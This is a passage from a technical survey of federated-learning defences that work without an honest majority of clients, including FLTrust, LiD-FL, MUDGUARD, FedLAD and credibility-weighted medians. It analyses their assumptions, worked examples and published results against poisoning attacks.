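The earlier impossibility argument implies that the server cannot tell from the updates alone which cluster is honest. The attackers' cluster may be the larger one, the tighter one, or the one with the more consistent record. A fall in held-out accuracy shows that the model is getting worse, but not which clients are responsible.

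## Defences that do not need an honest majority

Methods that work without an honest majority rely on a different assumption, such as that the server has a clean data set, and they are only as reliable as that assumption.

### Trusted data on the server

The most direct substitute is a small data set that the service provider collects and checks itself. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, use one with fewer than 100 examples. In each round, the server trains the current model on these examples to get its own update, g₀, and uses it as a reference:

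1. The server computes the cosine similarity between each client's update and g₀, and replaces negative values with zero. The result is the client's trust score.
2. It rescales every client's update to the length of g₀.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, weighting each by its trust score.

Attackers gain nothing by sending long updates, and an update that points away from g₀ gets no weight. The updates with nonzero weight are all within 90 degrees of g₀, so their average is too, and it is never longer than g₀. This holds for any number of attackers, provided at least one client scores above zero.

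Suppose the server's own update is 0.9 in the running example with six attackers at −9. The attackers score 0, the four honest clients score 1, and the output is 0.9. With a single parameter, the clients add nothing to the server's update. In larger models, honest clients contribute directions that the server's few examples miss, but attackers can do the same.

Suppose g₀ is (1, 0), four honest clients match it exactly, and six attackers each send (0.6, 0.8), which scores 0.6. The attackers then have 47 percent of the weight, and the output is (0.81, 0.38). If the honest clients' data differ so much from the server's that each scores only 0.2, the attackers have 82 percent of the weight. Assuming the honest clients' sideways components cancel out, the output is (0.53, 0.65), which points more sideways than along g₀.

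Cao and colleagues also tested attacks designed against FLTrust. With 60 percent of clients malicious and colluding, FLTrust's error on handwritten digits was 4 percent, the same as for plain averaging without attackers. The data in that test were evenly mixed across clients, which favours the method.

Kritharakis and colleagues use trusted data to test each client's whole model. The server measures each model's loss on this data, where a higher loss means worse predictions. It then splits the losses into a low group and a high group with 2-means clustering, which assigns each value to the nearer of two centres, and averages the models in the low group. The server does not need to know how many clients are malicious, and the method is meant to work even if only one client is honest.

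The argument for this is short. Let ε be the largest possible gap between a model's loss on the server's data and its true loss. If the server keeps only the model with the lowest measured loss, that loss cannot exceed the honest clients' average measured loss. Converting both sides to true losses adds at most ε each time:

true loss of the chosen model ≤ average true loss of the honest clients' models + 2ε.

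The attackers' models do not appear in the bound, but the bound assumes the server keeps only one model. The algorithm averages the whole low-loss group, which may include attackers. Suppose five honest models have losses near 1, four malicious models have losses of 3, and a fifth malicious model has a loss of 100. The two centres start at the lowest and highest losses, so the four models at 3 join the honest group. One extreme attacker can therefore keep the others from being excluded, as it can when a filter's cut-off depends on the standard deviation.

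The published tests did not include such an attack, because each attacker acted alone. With five of ten clients malicious, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 65 percent under all three attacks, compared with 67 percent without an attack. On handwritten digits with reversed labels, accuracy was 98.4 percent, while Multi-Krum's fell to 49.8 percent. No test had more than 50 percent malicious clients, so the results do not show that one honest client is enough. The server's trusted set was also large. For CIFAR-10, it held about 5,000 photographs from the standard test set, as many as each client had.

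A server can train on its trusted data as well as use it to judge clients. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* tests a filter that scores each update by its estimated reduction in the server's own loss, minus a penalty for the update's length, and drops the lower-scoring half. The server takes the geometric median of the remaining updates, limits the median's length, and trains the resulting model for a few steps on its own data.

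If 12 of the 20 clients in a round are malicious and the filter drops ten of them, eight of the remaining ten are honest, which gives the geometric median the honest majority it needs. If more than three quarters of the clients are malicious, even a perfect filter of this kind leaves a malicious majority, because it always keeps half the updates.

The table gives accuracy in percent on unevenly divided data. Half the attackers reversed their updates and the other half mislabelled their data. Without attackers, the geometric median reached 85.0 percent on handwritten characters and 71.4 percent on CIFAR-10.

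| Method | Characters, 30% malicious | Characters, 60% malicious | CIFAR-10, 30% malicious | CIFAR-10, 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 81.5 | 4.8 | 61.4 | 11.8 |
| With filter | 67.1 | 2.2 | 52.0 | 11.8 |
| With server training | 81.7 | 7.8 | 61.5 | 12.6 |
| With both | 83.3 | 77.3 | 64.7 | 44.6 |

Neither addition helped much on its own. When 30 percent of clients were malicious, using only the filter did harm because it also removed honest clients. The combination has no theoretical guarantee yet.

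### How closely the server's data must match

Cao and colleagues found that FLTrust works well as long as the server's data do not differ too much from the clients' combined data. The server-learning experiments suggest that the match can be quite loose. The server had only 900 images, which for the handwriting task were characters in a cursive computer font. For CIFAR-10 they were photographs from another collection that had no frogs, one of the ten classes. The images helped the server choose among clients, even though a model trained on them alone was at most about 22 percent accurate.

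A mismatch can reduce accuracy even without attackers. On a less uneven split of the handwriting data, with a filter that compared directions, accuracy without attackers fell from 85 to 61 percent when the server multiplied the small weight on its own data by 20. With 30 percent of clients malicious, the same change cut accuracy from 84 to 36 percent. According to the paper, the model settled where the server's loss was low, after which the filter rejected the clients' updates and learning stopped. The loss-based filter avoided this because it always keeps half the updates.

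A filter based on trusted data can reject updates from a clinic that treats a rare disease, as a median filter can. The trusted-data filter does this when the server has no examples of the disease. It can also miss a backdoor if the server's data doesn't contain the trigger.

### A list of models instead of one

Liu, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *LiD-FL*, object that representative trusted data can be hard to gather and may be unavailable in privacy-sensitive settings. Their server has no data and keeps a list of models, at least one of which should be good. This is called list-decodable learning, after a method in error-correcting codes. When a message is too corrupted to recover with certainty, a decoder can still return a short list that contains it. In the earlier example with groups centred at 0.92 and −9.08, a server cannot determine which group is honest, but it can return a list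 of both centres, which includes the honest group's.

Each round of LiD-FL has five steps:

1. The server picks one model from the list and one client, both at random.
2. The client trains the model on its own data and returns the update.
3. The server adds the updated model to the list and keeps the old one.
4. Every client votes for one model. Honest clients choose the one with the lowest loss on their own validation data.
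5. The server drops the model with the fewest votes.

If the list normally holds q models, clients vote on q + 1. Suppose all the honest clients vote for the same model. To eliminate it, the attackers must give each of the other q models at least as many votes, which takes q(1 − δ)n votes when they have only δn. The model is therefore safe if

q ≥ ⌊1/(1 − δ)⌋.

One model is enough when most clients are honest. If only four of ten clients are honest, a list of two models is enough, because the attackers would need eight votes to fill the list and have six.

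A longer list slows training because a round is sure to be useful only if the server picks both the best model and an honest client, which happens with probability at least (1 − δ)/q. The last column gives LiD-FL's lowest accuracy across six attacks when 35 clients train a neural network on handwritten characters.

| Honest clients | Models on the list | Chance of a useful round | Lowest accuracy |
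|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 60% | 74% |
| 40% | 2 | 20% | 71% |
| 20% | 5 | 4% | 58% |

The mean and both medians scored 5 percent or less under their worst attack, even when 60 percent of clients were honest. Their published results are identical for 40 and 20 percent honest clients, which looks like a copying error, so the comparison in the last row is doubtful. LiD-FL sometimes did worse, reaching 51 percent accuracy when 60 percent of clients sent random noise on CIFAR-10, compared with 57 percent for the mean and 62 percent for the coordinate-wise median. It also learns from only one client per round, and every client has to download and test the whole list.

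The convergence theorem requires the loss to be smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum), which excludes neural networks. It also requires that all clients' data come from the same distribution, that the server know a lower limit on the honest share, and that each honest client's estimate of a model's loss be accurate to within a fixed margin with high probability. Even under these conditions, an error remains that grows with q/(1 − δ), so it is five times as large with 20 percent honest clients as with 40.

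The theorem also needs enough clients that occasional mistakes do not overturn the honest clients' vote. With 40 percent honest clients, loss estimates that are right 99 percent of the time, and a 10 percent chance of failure over 1,500 rounds, the published formula requires 88 clients. The proof seems to drop a square in its last step, and restoring it raises the number to about 640. Both figures are well above the 35 clients that were enough in the experiments.

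The vote depends on clients having similar data. Honest clients with different data may prefer different models, and a split vote may not protect any of those clients.

Each client, rather than the server, tests the models on the list with its own data and chooses which one to use. This suits a hospital with plenty of test records better than a phone with a few dozen examples, and it doesn't help a provider that wants to release a single model. The accuracies in the table are for the model with the highest average score across all clients' test data. A real server could choose that model only if clients reported their scores truthfully.

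### A separate model for each group

*MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives different clients different models, so nobody has to choose one from a list. The system groups clients with similar updates, averages the updates within each group, and sends each average only to that group's members. In the running example with six attackers, the honest clients would get 0.9 and the attackers would get −9. It does not matter which group is larger, because the system does not need to identify the honest one.

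MUDGUARD describes each client by a list of its similarities to all the clients. It measures similarity as the cosine between two updates after subtracting the mean entry from each. Two clients are close if they resemble the same others. DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, then groups clients linked by chains of short distances, so the number of groups need not be known in advance.

In the main tests, 100 clients trained on handwritten digits, and 50 to 90 percent of them were malicious. The honest group's model was 94 to 98 percent accurate under every attack, compared with about 97 percent when only the honest clients trained. Backdoors with an ordinary trigger worked at most 0.5 percent of the time. A subtler backdoor mislabelled rare but genuine inputs, such as unusual sevens labelled as ones. Its success rate rose from 3 percent when half the clients were malicious to 9 percent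 when 90 percent were.

Instead of assuming an honest majority, the method assumes that honest updates resemble one another more than they resemble poisoned ones. This assumption is weakest early in training, when attackers who only poison their data still send fairly normal updates, so the groups mix honest and poisoned ones. Later rounds largely correct these mistakes. Attackers can imitate honest clients to join their group, but in the tests, those whose updates were similar enough to get in did little damage.

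Honest clients with very different data are a harder problem, because a hospital with unusual data can end up outside the main group and lose the benefit of collaborating. Even perfect grouping cannot make up for missing data, so if 90 of 100 clients are malicious, the honest model is trained on data from only ten.

An attacker that behaves honestly receives the honest group's model and could try to extract private information from it, so clients add noise to their updates. MUDGUARD also keeps updates private by splitting each one among several servers, fewer than half of which may be malicious. So although it does not need an honest majority of clients, it does need an honest majority of servers, unless the operator uses a single server that everyone trusts. For an image model trained on CIFAR-10, the cryptography raised the time per round from 24 to 48 seconds and the communication from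 0.76 to 5.9 gigabytes.

### Discarding redundant updates

FedLAD, which Xiong and colleagues tested with up to 80 percent malicious nodes, averages only a linearly independent set of client models, meaning a set in which no model is a weighted sum of the others. The server writes each client's model as one row of a matrix and finds this set with Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations. It discards the remaining models.

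The method discards a dependent model because it is a linear combination of the remaining ones. This makes the model redundant but doesn't prove that it is malicious. The method does help against exact copies. If six attackers send the same vector and four honest clients send independent ones, the server keeps five models, four of them honest.

The same rule can strengthen an attacker. If nine honest clients send (1, 0) and one attacker sends (0, 1), the server keeps one copy of each update, and the attacker's weight rises from 10 to 50 percent. In a model with a single parameter, every nonzero value is a multiple of every other, so the server would keep only one client, and the rule would not favour an honest one.

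Large models have the opposite problem. If the clients trained on different data, ten vectors with millions of entries are almost always linearly independent, and attackers who start from identical copies can make them independent by adding a little noise. In exact arithmetic, the filter would then keep every client, and FedLAD would reduce to the plain mean.

This fits the earlier finding that FedLAD usually failed once most nodes were malicious. Xiong and colleagues attribute its longer resistance on CIFAR-100 to the data set's 100 classes, which dilute the effect of swapping two labels. FedLAD still outperformed the five methods it was compared with, but the linear algebra does not explain why.

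### Weighting clients by credibility

A median can also withstand a malicious majority if attackers' votes count for less. Suppose a share p of the clients is malicious, each honest client has credibility c_h, and each attacker has credibility c_a. The weighted median stays within the honest range as long as the attackers hold less than half the total credibility:

p × c_a < (1 − p) × c_h.

Solving for p gives the threshold

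p* = c_h / (c_h + c_a).

With credibilities of 0.8 for honest clients and 0.2 for malicious ones, p* is 0.8, so the weighted median tolerates any malicious share below 80 percent. Among 100 clients, 79 attackers have a total weight of 15.8 and the 21 honest clients have 16.8. In the running example with six attackers at −9, the honest clients hold 3.2 of the 4.4 total weight, and the weighted median is 0.9. Equal credibilities give the usual threshold of one half. If the server swaps the two values, the threshold falls to 20 percent.

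Abasıkeleş-Turgut derives this threshold for vehicles that rate one another's reports. In simulations where 40 percent of vehicles were attackers that constantly sent false reports and ratings, the system's score for detecting attackers (where 1 is perfect) was 0.86 with the weighted median and 0.36 with the plain median. Attackers never exceeded 40 percent of all vehicles in these tests, so they formed majorities only among the raters of particular vehicles. The result supports the weighting, but none of the simulations came close to having 80 percent malicious vehicles overall.

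The formula does not specify where reliable credibility scores would come from. In the vehicle system, a rater's credibility depends on how closely it agreed with past medians, so the scores are meaningful only if attackers did not control those medians. If everyone starts with the same credibility, the threshold in the first round is one half, and honest raters need a majority at the start to gain their later advantage. Attackers can also build credibility by behaving well until an attack is worthwhile.

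Abasıkeleş-Turgut also tried weighting raters by their credibility multiplied by their general trust score, which is based on reputation, but the results were worse. When there were many attackers, they had become more trusted than honest vehicles, and the combined weight carried that error into the median.

A more reliable score would need evidence that attackers cannot vote on, such as performance on the server's trusted data or a long-standing contract with a known hospital. The combined weight of newcomers would also need a limit, because fake accounts can cost almost nothing. If 20 established honest clients each have credibility 0.8, an attacker can reach half the total with 80 new accounts that each have credibility 0.2.
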